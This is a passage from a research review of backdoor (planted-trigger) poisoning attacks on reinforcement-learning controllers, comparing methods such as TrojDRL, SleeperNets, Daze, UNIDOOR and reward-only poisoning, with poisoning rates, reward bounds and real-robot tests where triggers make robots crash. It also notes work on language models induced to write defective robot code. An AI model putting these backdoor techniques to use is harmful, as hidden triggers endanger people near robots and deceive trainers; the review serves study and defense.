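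The length of each disruption matters in much the same way as the size of a reward change. On Hopper, the success rate at the shortest setting never rose above about 40%, even with 2% of steps triggered. The longest setting, sixteen times as long, reached 95% with only 0.25% triggered. Showing the trigger more often didn't reliably help, and combining the longest disruptions with the highest trigger rate reduced the clean return by about a third.

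Daze also worked with other learning algorithms. It succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on the three standard robots with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. With DQN on Breakout, it succeeded 74% of the time at a 0.3% trigger rate and 90% at 1%.

The researchers then ran the two custom controllers on real robots. In the Intersection task, a small wheeled robot normally waited for another robot to pass, but drove into the other robot when a foam plus sign hung in front of it. In the Waiter task, a larger robot was carrying a ball on a plate when it spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues believe these are the first planted triggers to cause harmful behavior in real robots. Their evidence is videos and recorded velocities from a few runs, which show that the behavior can transfer to hardware but not how often it does.

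*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) had already described an attack of this kind that doesn't tamper with rewards, although Daze has been called the first and only one. The victim trains against an opponent downloaded from someone else. The opponent plays only legal moves, but after making a certain sequence of them, it checks whether the victim responds with the target actions. If so, the opponent starts losing on purpose, which raises the victim's unaltered rewards. With triggers in 3% of the training data, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90%, and triggering the behavior cut the victim's return by 80%.

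### What a reward budget leaves out

In Q\*bert, an attacker can exchange one kind of control for another. All three attacks in the table below almost always succeeded, with little or no loss of clean return.

| Attack on Q\*bert | Triggered steps | Reward changes | Other tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets, no limits | 0.03% or less | Can go far outside the normal range | Observations |
| Q-Incept | 0.03% | Within the normal range | Observations and many recorded actions |
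| Daze | 0.3% | None | Observations and the outcomes of actions |

Daze inserts the trigger at least ten times as often as the other two attacks and disrupts a further 0.12% of steps, yet it would rank as harmless if judged by reward changes alone. A low number of reward changes is therefore reassuring only if the trainer has good reason to trust the simulator, the stored observations and actions, and any other agents in the environment. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because trainers can inspect the code, although they note that inspection isn't infallible.

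The finished controller also needs protection, because even an accurate record of every training reward would not reveal an attack made after training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in controllers for six Atari games without access to any training, validation or test data.

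## Can reward changes alone do it, without inserting the trigger?

An attacker who controls only the rewards can plant a triggered behavior, at least in small simulated tasks. But the attacker can change rewards only in states that the controller reaches by itself, and can't make the trigger appear by, for example, putting a yellow pallet in front of the warehouse cart. In most published experiments, the researchers either made the trigger common during training or altered rewards at far more steps than TrojDRL or SleeperNets did. Nobody has yet shown that changing rewards alone can work at the tiny poisoning rates of those two attacks.

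Tampering with the reward function also differs from editing a few stored rewards. In the earlier pallet example, the attacker altered only 1,000 of 200,000 rewards. A tampered function returns the false reward all 200,000 times, so no correct rewards remain to reverse the preference, and it doesn't fade as training continues. But the attacker can no longer choose how many rewards to alter, because that depends on how often the cart passes the pallet. It is 2% of steps for this pallet, or 0.01% for one that the cart passes only 1,000 times in 10 million steps.

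### A target policy that differs in a few states

Theoretical papers usually study whether an attacker can impose a complete target policy. A planted trigger is a case of this in which the target policy differs from the normal one only in states with a pallet. Zhang and colleagues study a similar case, in which the attacker can target actions in some states and accept any action in the rest.

The limits given earlier on the size of reward changes for a single triggered state follow from a short argument. If no reward changes by more than Δ, every entry in the learner's table eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its true value, because discounted changes of Δ at every future step add up to that amount. To reverse a gap of g between two actions, the attacker can raise one entry and lower the other, so the attack fails if 2Δ/(1 − γ) is less than g, or equivalently if Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2.

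Zhang and colleagues establish the upper limit by constructing an attack that works. They first choose the values the learner should learn, then calculate the rewards that produce them. They raise the value of the target action and lower the values of the other actions in target states, leaving values in all other states unchanged.

In the earlier state, the correct action is worth 10 and the target action 7, with γ at 0.9. Adding 1.6 to the target action's reward and subtracting 1.6 from the correct action's reward changes their values to 8.6 and 8.4. The state's value falls from 10 to 8.6, so the cart would learn to avoid aisles with pallets. To prevent this, the attacker adds the discounted loss, 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, to the reward for the step that leads into the state. SleeperNets later used the same kind of compensation.

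In the tabular case, an attacker can achieve both aims with a fixed reward function, without inserting the trigger. If triggered states don't lead to one another, each change only has to be slightly more than half the gap. The general limit of (1 + γ)/2 times the gap also holds when they do.

### Fixed rules and attacks that watch the learner

Zhang and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if each change depends only on the state, the action and the next state, the same information available to an ordinary reward function. In an adaptive attack, each change also depends on the learner's current table of values, so the changes adjust as the learner improves.

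A non-adaptive attack can be far slower than an adaptive one because it has to wait until random exploration has covered the whole environment, which can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack works on one target state at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the initial state. It temporarily rewards moves that lead the learner to that state, plants the target action, and then moves on to the next.

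They tested both kinds on a chain of five states, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall whenever it was in the leftmost state. They measured each attack by the number of steps, out of 100,000, at which the learner's table did not yet favor the target policy. This measures delay and doesn't count altered rewards.

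| Attack | Largest allowed change | Steps without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, built from the theory | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, built from the theory | 1 | 30 |
| Adaptive, improved by a learning algorithm | 1 | 13 |

The adaptive attacks depended heavily on large reward changes, while the non-adaptive attacks benefited only slightly from them. When changes were limited to at most 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones. As the chain length increased from 3 to 12 states, the delay grew exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive attacks.

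Rewards can therefore make a controller encounter a rare natural trigger more often. An attacker could reward the cart for visiting the aisles where yellow pallets usually stand. But the cart behaves abnormally while those rewards last, and the fast attack needs access to the learner's values, which a reward function normally doesn't have. The bound on the attack's delay also grows very quickly with the number of target states. With two actions and 10% random exploration, one term in the bound is multiplied by 20 for each target state, so the factor is 20 for one state and 3.2 million for five.

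For the five-state chain, the theory rules out attacks with reward changes below 0.0069 and guarantees success above 0.132, but it leaves the wide range between them undecided. Every attack in the test succeeded with changes of 0.1, so attacks can succeed below the upper limit.

### Paying only when the learner disobeys

Rangi and colleagues asked how the total amount of tampering grows with the length of training. Their attacker only lowers the rewards for actions other than the target action, so it has almost nothing left to change once the learner is choosing the target action.

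The argument uses regret, the total reward a learner gives up compared with always following the best policy. Good learning algorithms keep regret on the order of √T over T episodes. Suppose the altered rewards make the target policy better than any deviation by at least ε. Each deviation then adds at least ε to the regret, so there can be at most about √T/ε deviations, and the attacker has to change rewards only for those. Ignoring constants, that is at most 1,000 deviations in a million episodes (0.1%) and 10,000 in 100 million (0.01%), so the share shrinks as training gets longer.

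Changing rewards alone works if the attacker can make them as low as it likes. It can fail if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, as a small example from Rangi and colleagues shows. Restated for the cart, the example has two rooms and an episode of two steps. Staying in room 1 earns 0.25, staying in room 2 earns 0.6, and moving between the rooms earns 1. The attacker wants the cart to stay where it is.

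From room 1, staying twice earns 0.5. The attacker can lower the reward for moving only to 0. The cart can then move to room 2 and stay there for the second step, earning 0.6, so moving is still better by 0.1. A reward of −0.2 for moving would make the attack work, but it is below the allowed limit.

The attack would also work if the attacker raised the reward for staying in room 1 to 1. Rangi and colleagues rule this out because the attacker would have to change rewards in nearly every episode, so the total tampering would grow in proportion to T. Their result therefore shows that bounded reward changes can't always impose a policy if the total tampering must grow more slowly than T.

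This restriction matters much less for a planted trigger. If the triggered state occurs at 0.01% of steps, an attacker who rewards the target action every time alters about 1,000 rewards in 10 million steps and 10,000 in 100 million. The number of altered rewards grows in proportion to training, which counts as failure in the theory, but the poisoning rate stays at 0.01%. Bounded rewards can still stop the attacker if the target action lowers the controller's return enough.

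### Environments that resist

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an attack can succeed with little change to the rewards. The test applies to linear environments, in which a list of numbers called features describes each pair of state and action, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features. The probability of reaching each next state is also a weighted sum of the features.

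They call an environment attackable if, for any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, some attack makes it follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes at a *sublinear* total cost. Sublinear means that the cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average cost per episode shrinks toward zero. Whether this is possible depends on an optimization problem, a convex quadratic program, that standard software can solve. The program looks for altered reward weights that make the margin ε as large as possible under three conditions:

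- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action is better than each other action by at least ε.
- The reward for the target action stays the same in those states.
- The weights stay below a fixed size.

An attack that needs few reward changes exists exactly when the largest possible ε is above zero. In the two-room example, the program returns −0.1, so the attack falls short by 0.1 and no such attack exists. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover Zhang and colleagues' upper limit as a special case.

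If the largest ε is zero or negative, they call the environment intrinsically robust. Even a learner with no special defenses then forces the attacker to keep changing rewards at a steady rate. Robustness can come from features that tie rewards together. Suppose the cart can drive at speed 1, 2 or 3, and the learner assumes that the reward is some weight times the speed. A positive weight makes 3 the best speed, and a negative weight makes 1 the best. No value of the weight makes 2 the single best speed, so an attacker who wants the cart to drive at speed 2 can't succeed. A table with a separate entry for each speed would not offer this protection, and neither would a flexible neural network.

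The researchers tested the program on three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, swinging a pendulum upright, and making a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah run. Because these tasks aren't linear, the researchers first trained a network to find features that make each task approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 learned versions that the program labeled vulnerable and 100 it labeled robust, then attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

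| Task | Attack reached its goal in "vulnerable" versions | Attack failed in "robust" versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but the labels "vulnerable" and "robust" describe the learned features rather than the task itself. Training the features involves chance, so the same task came out vulnerable in some versions and robust in others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original environment. Passing the test in one linear version does not show that a robot task is safe.

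The attacks also changed behavior everywhere, without a trigger. They made the robot run backward, the car climb the opposite hill and the pendulum stay at a right angle.

### Why these guarantees can miss a rare state

A guarantee for a whole policy allows a small share of exceptions, and every appearance of a rare trigger can fall within that share. Suppose the pallet appears in 0.1% of a million episodes, or 1,000 episodes. If the guarantee allows about √T deviations in T episodes, it also allows about 1,000, so the learner could ignore the pallet every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

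Analyzing the learner's regret gives the same result. Ignoring the pallet adds to the learner's regret only in the few episodes where the pallet appears, so a good learner can have low regret long before it has learned the planted response. Up to constants, a √T regret guarantee starts to constrain the learner's response to a trigger with frequency p only after about 1/p² episodes, which is a million in this example.

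Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove a weaker bound for an attacker who doesn't know the environment. It requires additional assumptions, and both the cost and the number of deviations can grow like T^¾. The guarantee would then need about 1/p⁴ episodes, or a trillion. These figures are only the points at which the proofs begin to apply, and a real learner may pick up the response much sooner.

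Zhang and colleagues found that rarely visited target states were hard to attack in practice. When they had a standard learning algorithm search for an attack from scratch, it never achieved all the target actions on any test problem. It succeeded only in target states that the victim visited often. Starting the search from their hand-designed attack, which steers the victim to each target state, fixed this.

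The guarantees don't cover triggers that never occur in training, because the conditions in Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' program apply only to states that the target policy visits. If no yellow pallet enters the simulated warehouse, the cart can't learn anything about yellow pallets under any reward function.

### Natural triggers that the researchers made common

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) describes an early test of natural triggers. In its LavaWorld task, the controller must cross a small grid to a green square without stepping into lava. A "river" of lava with one gap divides the grid, and the researchers added a separate line of three lava squares. The trigger was the cross or T shape that appears when this line touches the river.

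The attack changed the reward function but not the controller's observations. When the trigger, a cross, appeared in those observations, the function rewarded only stepping into one of the cross's lava squares. Otherwise, it gave the usual rewards. After 40 million steps of training with PPO, the controller reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger and stepped into the cross in 94 of 100 with it.

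This is close to a demonstration with a tampered reward function, but the researchers also controlled where the lava went. They could choose the positions of the river, the gap and the extra line, so they could produce the cross whenever they wanted. They don't report what share of episodes contained it. Across their experiments, training often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the data contained the trigger, and getting the balance right was often critical.

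Their second test comes closer to changing only the reward. In Pursuit, several controllers work together to surround a randomly moving target. The researchers continued training an already trained controller with a new reward function, which rewarded it for being one step away from surrounding the target and penalized it for surrounding it. After about 1.2 million steps, the controller often moved to within one step of surrounding the target without closing in.

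It is debatable whether this counts as a planted trigger. Every successful hunt passes through the almost-surrounding position, so the controller now fails at its main task, and a user who tested it would notice at once.

Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, extended this work to four environments. They note that altering only the reward can be enough for some planted behaviors. They also considered a changed reward function apparently mandatory, which Rathbun and colleagues have since disproved with Daze. In the first three tasks below, which take place on a grid, they trained on eight normal environments and two poisoned ones in parallel. Their versions of the tasks were:

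- **LavaWorld.** The trigger multiplied the observed numbers or added a constant to them, so it was artificial. The controller earned a reward for entering lava and nothing for reaching the goal.
- **Randomized LavaWorld.** Ten lava squares lay in random places, and the trigger was five of them in the shape of a plus sign. The controller had to enter one of those five.
- **Colorful Memory.** The controller had to remember an object and find its match at the end of a corridor. A particular pattern of wall colors meant that it should choose the wrong object.
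- **Modified Safety Gymnasium.** A simulated three-wheeled car drove to a green circle while blocks wandered around it. When two blocks stood at certain angles to the car, the reward function favored a red hazard circle instead.

The controllers that the researchers selected for closer study entered the plus sign 93% of the time, chose the wrong object 100% of the time and drove to the hazard 98% of the time, while succeeding at least 98% of the time without the trigger. In the first three environments, however, the researchers selected controllers partly for their success, so the counts of all training runs are a better measure of how often the method worked.

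| Environment | Untampered runs that learned the normal task | Poisoned runs that learned the planted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld (artificial trigger) | 92% | 54% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 13% |
| Colorful Memory | 50% | 67% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% | 99.6% |

A run counts as a success if the controller got the behavior right at least 95% of the time. Randomized LavaWorld was by far the hardest case. Only 99 of 741 poisoned runs succeeded there, even with the trigger in a fifth of the training environments. The trigger, a plus sign, may have been hard to learn because it consists of the same squares as the ordinary hazards around it. The car, by contrast, learned its natural trigger almost every time.

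In Colorful Memory, controllers often chose the wrong object when the wall colors merely resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these errors by filling four of the eight normal environments with such near misses, in which the controller still had to choose the right object. Someone who controls only the reward function couldn't add those environments. Training also took hundreds of millions of steps, though the researchers attribute this to the networks with memory that the task requires.

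The triggers were natural in the sense that the environment could have produced them, but the researchers placed them. In Randomized LavaWorld, they put the plus sign in or near the controller's view. If the ten lava squares fall at random, a plus sign should appear only about once in several thousand episodes, so it appeared in the poisoned training roughly a thousand times as often as it would by chance. In Colorful Memory, the main trigger is one of about 10 million equally likely patterns of nine colored squares. A reward change that depended on this pattern appearing by chance would probably not happen even once in a million episodes.

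Another trigger in the same environment was more practical for an attacker who can change only rewards. It was a pattern of three colored squares near the start. Only 216 patterns are possible, so each appears by chance in about 0.5% of episodes. Ashcraft and colleagues also trained controllers with this trigger, but again put it in two of every ten environments.

### Experiments that left the trigger to chance

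Jiang, Liu and Kong, in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested an attack in which the trigger occurs without the attacker inserting it. The victim is a simulated robot whose reward is a score for how well its path satisfies a formal specification, such as "eventually reach the goal and always stay away from hazards". The trigger is coming within 0.3 units of an unsafe area, and the attacker's aim is for the robot to then drive into that area.

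In the version called weak and passive, the attacker changes only the reward. The attacker penalizes the robot for entering the zone near a hazard, rewards it inside the zone for doing the opposite of what the specification requires, and gives a final bonus for a safety violation. The penalty serves much the same purpose as the compensation in Zhang and colleagues' construction, but its sign is reversed because the rewards inside the zone are now attractive. Without the penalty, the robot would seek out hazards from far away.

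The robot trained with PPO for 10 million steps, and the attacker could poison between 0.5% and 2% of them. The table gives the share of 1,000 test episodes in which the robot violated the safety rule. The last column gives results for a stronger attacker who also replaces the robot's actions during training.

| Task | Rewards only, 0.5% poisoned | Rewards only, 2% poisoned | Rewards and actions, 2% poisoned |
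|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 24.8% | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Circle | 12.8% | 28.8% | 36.8% |
| Push | 48.4% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Button | 33.8% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

These rates include violations that a normally trained robot would also have committed, so they aren't pure attack success rates. The increase in violations as tampering rose from 0.5% to 2% is better evidence that the tampering had an effect. On Push, for example, the violation rate went from 48% to 83%.

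Jiang and colleagues also tested an attacker who inserts an artificial trigger, a false reading from the acceleration sensor, and alters rewards but not actions. Across four tasks and four poisoning rates, the attack that used a natural trigger and changed only rewards produced more violations in 11 of the 16 comparisons. This doesn't show that natural triggers generally work better, because their natural trigger occurs right next to a hazard, where one short wrong move can cause a violation, while the false sensor reading is unrelated to where the hazards are.

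The attack altered 50,000 to 200,000 steps, and some changes were large. Jiang and colleagues proved that the entrance penalty must exceed γ/(1 − γ) times the size of the worst score in the trigger zone, where γ is the discount factor. Their discount factor was 0.99, which makes the multiplier 99, and they used a penalty of 50.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, making small changes to a great many rewards. Their attacker can access the stored training data but changes only the rewards. One network estimates values under the altered rewards, and a second learns how much to adjust each reward to make a chosen target policy optimal while keeping the total change as small as possible.

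The triggers were states that a normally trained controller seldom encounters. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the trigger was a cart position more than 0.5 to the right of center, and the target action was to keep pushing right. For the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2D, the trigger was a certain head angle, and the target action made the robot fall. The table shows how much the return changed compared with an untampered controller, averaged over five runs.

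| Task | Change with the trigger | Change without it |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −71% | −0.6% |
| Hopper | −82% | −2.2% |
| Walker2D | −71% | −4.6% |

These are good results from six settings of the attack's strength. At other settings, the robots lost up to 26% of their normal return, and on CartPole the weaker settings reduced the triggered return by only 5% to 34%. A fall in return also doesn't prove that the controller took the target action, because it might have done something else harmful. The reward changes were enough to plant the behavior, but in testing the researchers produced the triggers by hand, by setting the cart's position or changing the observed angle, instead of waiting for them to occur.

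On CartPole, the attack did about as well as a simpler rule that alters fewer rewards. The researchers tried three simpler rules, all of which change rewards only in triggered states. One gives the highest reward for the target action in those states and the lowest for any other action, which is about what a crudely tampered reward function would do. The controller trained under this rule balanced the pole for 496 of a possible 500 steps normally and for 7 when the trigger was present. Under the more elaborate attack, the figures were 497 and 8.

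The main difference was in the size of the changes. Averaged over triggered states, the distortion was 1.64 for the elaborate attack and 5.00 for the simple rule. Averaged over all states, the figures were closer, at 1.58 and 1.99. Zhang, Lu and colleagues explain that their attack spreads subtle changes over many ordinary states, which together influence what the controller does in triggered ones. The same effect makes the lower limit in the theory so small. It shrinks each change by increasing the number of changes, so it doesn't support the idea that a few altered rewards are enough.

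The averages also suggest that the triggered region made up about 40% of the sampled states. A trained controller stays near the center and rarely goes there, but an untrained one probably enters it often. CartPole may therefore have offered many chances to apply the simple rule early in training, and a trigger that is rare from the start would be a harder test.

### How the exposure compares

| Attack | How the trigger got into training | Extent of poisoning |
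|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Attacker inserted it | 0.025% of steps |
| BadRL | Attacker inserted it | 0.002% to 0.003% of steps |
| SleeperNets, lowest | Attacker inserted it | 0.0006% of steps |
| Ashcraft and colleagues | Researchers placed a natural pattern | 20% of environments in the grid tasks |
| Jiang and colleagues | Occurred by itself | 0.5% to 2% of steps |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Occurred by itself | Potentially every reward |

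The 20% from Ashcraft and colleagues is a share of environments, while the rates for TrojDRL and SleeperNets are shares of steps. The real difference is therefore smaller than the raw ratios, in which 20% is 800 times TrojDRL's rate and more than 30,000 times the lowest rate for SleeperNets. In the lava tasks, the controller earns nothing until it reaches the goal or enters lava, so the tampering affects at most about one reward per poisoned episode. If an episode lasts 20 steps, that is around 1% of all steps.

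None of these experiments was designed to find the smallest amount of poisoning that works. Ashcraft and colleagues call their method "arguably inefficient" and suggest optimizing it. Jiang and colleagues started at 0.5%, and their success rates were still rising at 2% on most tasks. The high figures therefore don't show that natural triggers need this much exposure.

Xu and colleagues altered rewards at only a small fraction of steps on several standard control tasks, but they were trying to make the whole policy perform badly, which is easier than planting a triggered behavior.

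A direct test would leave the environment unchanged, pick a trigger that already occurs at perhaps 0.01% of steps, and change the reward only at those steps. The poisoning rate would be lower than TrojDRL's. According to the visit calculation given earlier, a tabular controller could learn the response with enough training, but no one seems to have published such a result for a neural network.

### Reward code

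No one appears to have published an attack in which a victim trains a controller with tampered reward code, whether a person or a language model wrote the code. Ashcraft and Karra showed that altered reward functions can plant a behavior, but they ran the whole experiment themselves and arranged for the trigger to appear. They didn't test whether the same function would work in a training setup someone else designed.

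*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) is the closest work on generated code, though it covers a different kind of program. Its attacks caused language models to write robot-control programs with hidden defects. Robots running these programs carried out the attacker's chosen behavior, in simulated tasks and in the real world. Having the agents check the programs' behavior prevented some of the harm.

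Those programs control the robot directly, so a defect takes effect as soon as its condition is met. A defect in reward code would first have to change what a controller learns. The 2024 attacks show that a language model can be made to write harmful code for robots, but not whether defective reward code would change a controller's learning in this way.

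## Do the small fractions hold for continuous control, robots and recorded data?

Planted triggers also work on simulated robots, on a few real ones and in controllers that learn from recorded data. But researchers have used much higher poisoning rates there, mostly between 0.25% and 10%, compared with BadRL's 0.002% to 0.003% on Atari games. Few of them looked for the lowest rate that works, so their figures don't show that robots need more poisoning. So far, though, the lowest rates have been shown only on controllers with a handful of possible actions.

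### What counts as the target action

An Atari controller either chooses the target move or doesn't. A robot's controller usually outputs numbers, such as a torque for each joint, and almost never outputs exactly the number the attacker wants. Suppose the warehouse cart can steer anywhere from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the target action is −1. A poisoned cart that steers at −0.9 when the yellow square is in view will probably hit the same wall, but it hasn't taken the exact target action. Researchers therefore need to set a tolerance around the target, and the success rate depends on how wide they make it.

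In their UNIDOOR experiments, Ma and colleagues counted an action as a success if it was within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 from the target. The Daze rule allowed each component of the action to be off by up to 0.2. The cart that steers at −0.9 fails under the UNIDOOR rule but succeeds under the Daze rule.

The difference between the two rules grows with the number of motors. Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, has six. If each motor is off by 0.03, the total distance is about 0.073, which fails UNIDOOR's rule and easily meets Daze's. If a controller set all six motors at random and the target lay in the middle of their range, it would meet Daze's rule about once in 16,000 tries and UNIDOOR's about once in 800 million. Real policies don't choose actions at random, but these odds help explain why forcing the target action matters so much in continuous control.

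In Ma and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, the target actions ran every motor at full power in one direction or the other. Such targets may be easier to hit than intermediate power levels, because simulators often reduce excessive commands to the limit. This could be why their attack, without forced actions, still succeeded 42% of the time on these robots.

The tolerance also affects training, because it determines which actions earn the bonus. UNIDOOR rewards actions inside the tolerance and penalizes all others. Small increases in the tolerance did not raise the success rate. Ma and colleagues suggest that a wider tolerance makes the link between the trigger and the target action less clear.

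### Adjusting the reward during training

UNIDOOR sets its reward bonus during training rather than in advance. It first observes some untampered training and sets the bonus midway between the lowest and highest rewards seen. It then raises the bonus in steps until the trigger's success rate levels off. After that, it lowers the bonus if the clean return is falling and raises it if the success rate is falling, halving the remaining search range each time. The procedure doesn't limit the bonus to the environment's normal reward range.

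The table gives results for the tasks with continuous actions, averaged over three training runs. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the clean return. The last column shows results with TrojDRL's fixed rewards of +1 and −1. Predator-prey and WorldCom involve several controllers, trained with DDPG (an algorithm for continuous actions) or MADDPG (its version for groups of controllers).

| Task | Learner | UNIDOOR | Fixed +1 and −1 |
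|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO | 82% / 100% | 65% / 100% |
| Bipedal Walker | PPO | 89% / 88% | 88% / 97% |
| Hopper | PPO | 85% / 82% | 100% / 44% |
| Reacher | PPO | 99% / 99% | 100% / 95% |
| Half Cheetah | PPO | 97% / 84% | 95% / 66% |
| Predator-prey | DDPG | 78% / 94% | 3% / 100% |
| WorldCom | DDPG | 98% / 93% | 3% / 97% |
| Predator-prey | MADDPG | 62% / 86% | 4% / 100% |
| WorldCom | MADDPG | 65% / 100% | 17% / 100% |

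On the five tasks with continuous actions and a single controller, UNIDOOR's success rate averaged 90%, slightly above its 88% on four tasks with discrete actions. A trigger can therefore be as reliable with continuous actions as with discrete ones if the attacker can force the target action and adjust the reward. However, the clean return was lower on the continuous tasks, averaging 91% compared with 99% on the discrete ones.

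The results with fixed rewards show why adjusting the reward helps. A reward of 1 was large enough to ruin Hopper's normal performance but too small to plant the trigger in most of the multi-agent controllers. When Ma and colleagues turned off this adjustment in UNIDOOR, the attack's success rate fell from 89% to 1% on the simulated robots and from 53% to 3% on the multi-agent tasks. The initial bonus was presumably far too small on those tasks. An attacker limited to the normal reward range might have the same difficulty, although the experiment doesn't test that directly.

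These results give little indication of how few steps are enough. Ma and colleagues don't give a poisoning rate for their main experiments. The separate test mentioned earlier used rates from one step in 64 (1.6%) to one in 16 (6.3%). Even the lowest is about 60 times TrojDRL's rate. Since the results hardly changed across that range, the minimum is probably well below 1.6%.

The effect of a given poisoning rate can also depend on the number of triggers. When Ma and colleagues planted several triggers in one controller, the average success rate fell from 85% to 68%. They point out that the controller then has to learn more responses from the same amount of poisoning.

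The triggers in these experiments were also easy to tell apart from normal observations. Each replaced a single sensor reading with a fixed value. In CartPole, one trigger set the cart's velocity reading to 100, far beyond anything the cart reaches while balancing a pole.

### Adjusting the trigger, and changing the learner

*TooBadRL* describes an attack that optimizes the trigger. Once the controller's normal performance levels off, the attack finds the sensor reading that most influences the policy's actions, then searches for the value that pushes the policy furthest toward the target action. The researchers tested it on nine control tasks with three learners: PPO, TRPO (an older relative of PPO) and A2C (a form of advantage actor-critic). The table shows the success rate and normalized clean return, averaged over ten runs, for the five tasks that have continuous actions in UNIDOOR's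 experiments.

| Task | PPO | TRPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 90% / 94% | 74% / 93% | 65% / 70% |
| Bipedal Walker | 95% / 89% | 69% / 90% | 58% / 61% |
| Hopper | 98% / 94% | 78% / 96% | 59% / 65% |
| Reacher | 92% / 86% | 78% / 87% | 56% / 70% |
| Half Cheetah | 89% / 82% | 76% / 80% | 54% / 57% |

The learning algorithm affected the attack's success rate more than the type of action did. Across all nine tasks, the success rate averaged 94% with PPO, 78% with TRPO and 63% with A2C. With PPO, it was only slightly lower on the continuous tasks (93%) than on the discrete ones (95%). The attack may not have caused the low clean returns with A2C, because they were also low under most of the other attacks in the comparison. A2C is not always hard to poison, since TrojDRL succeeded against a parallel version of it on Atari games.

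The paper gives an average success rate of 83% for Half Cheetah, but the three results behind that figure average 73%. Its rerun of UNIDOOR on Hopper with PPO succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 85% in Ma and colleagues' own tests.

*TooBadRL* doesn't report a poisoning rate, and its attack varies the rate as it runs. The attack poisons more often when its success rate is below half the target, and less often when the clean return is below half of its own target. Without a reported rate, we can't tell whether the better trigger reduced the number of poisoned steps, as BadRL's trigger did on Breakout.

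The trigger's value had a large effect on the overall score, which the researchers calculated as the harmonic mean of success rate and clean return, with a maximum of 1. On Hopper, the optimized value scored 0.98, the sensor's median reading 0.70, its highest reading 0.41 and a random value 0.16. But in the side experiment described earlier, restoring BadRL's tuned trigger made little difference on control tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because BadRL tunes its trigger by a different method and that experiment attacked trained controllers.

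Timing also mattered. Hopper's normal performance stayed near zero throughout training when the attack began at the start. Starting the attack about 40% to 50% of the way through gave nearly the best results. Ma and colleagues had found no such loss when they removed their own delay, but it was much shorter, ending after ten episodes or once normal performance reached 5% of its range. If an attacker waits until halfway through training, the rate over the whole run is half the rate during the attack, so the same attack can be described by two different percentages.

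### From the simulator to a real robot

A simulated robot carries out whatever command the policy outputs. On a real robot, other software usually checks the command first and may limit the speed, smooth out sudden changes or brake before an obstacle. A cart that has learned to drive into a wall may therefore stop short of it.

*Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakening of a planted behavior "attenuation" and studies it on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The figures match those cited earlier from *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, so this appears to be the same experiment, and the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

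The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the target behaviors were turning left, turning right, driving straight toward an obstacle and stopping. The researchers trained a normal policy in a simulator, then poisoned a further round of training. In each batch, they took the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, pasted an image of the patch into the camera picture and trained the policy toward the target behavior. The patch varied in appearance, and they also changed its apparent size, angle and lighting to imitate what a real camera would see.

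The 5% is a share of the second round only. As a share of all training it would be lower, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps in either round.

Huang and colleagues chose steps with large advantages because those steps normally change a PPO policy the most. But the poisoned steps had their own training objective, in which the advantage does not set the size of the update. The benefit may instead come from the situations in which large advantages occur. If many of those situations are close to obstacles, the policy would have been trained to respond in the same places where the researchers later put the patch.

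The new attack was compared with three older ones at the same 5% budget. An attack succeeded if the robot carried out the target behavior after seeing the patch, with all its safety software running. The clean success rate is the share of trials without the patch in which the robot reached the goal.

| Attack | Success with PPO | Clean success with PPO | Success with TRPO | Clean success with TRPO |
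|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

The older attacks did far worse than on Atari games, even with 200 times TrojDRL's original poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues attribute this to both the safety software and the variability of real camera images. Their experiments better support the explanation about images. Their attack's success rate fell to 43.4% when they replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one, and to 56.7% when they removed the changes in size, angle and lighting.

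The researchers report no results for the same controllers in the simulator, or on the robot with the safety software switched off, so they didn't measure attenuation separately. The settings of the older attacks may also have contributed. The researchers don't say, for instance, which reward constant they used for SleeperNets.

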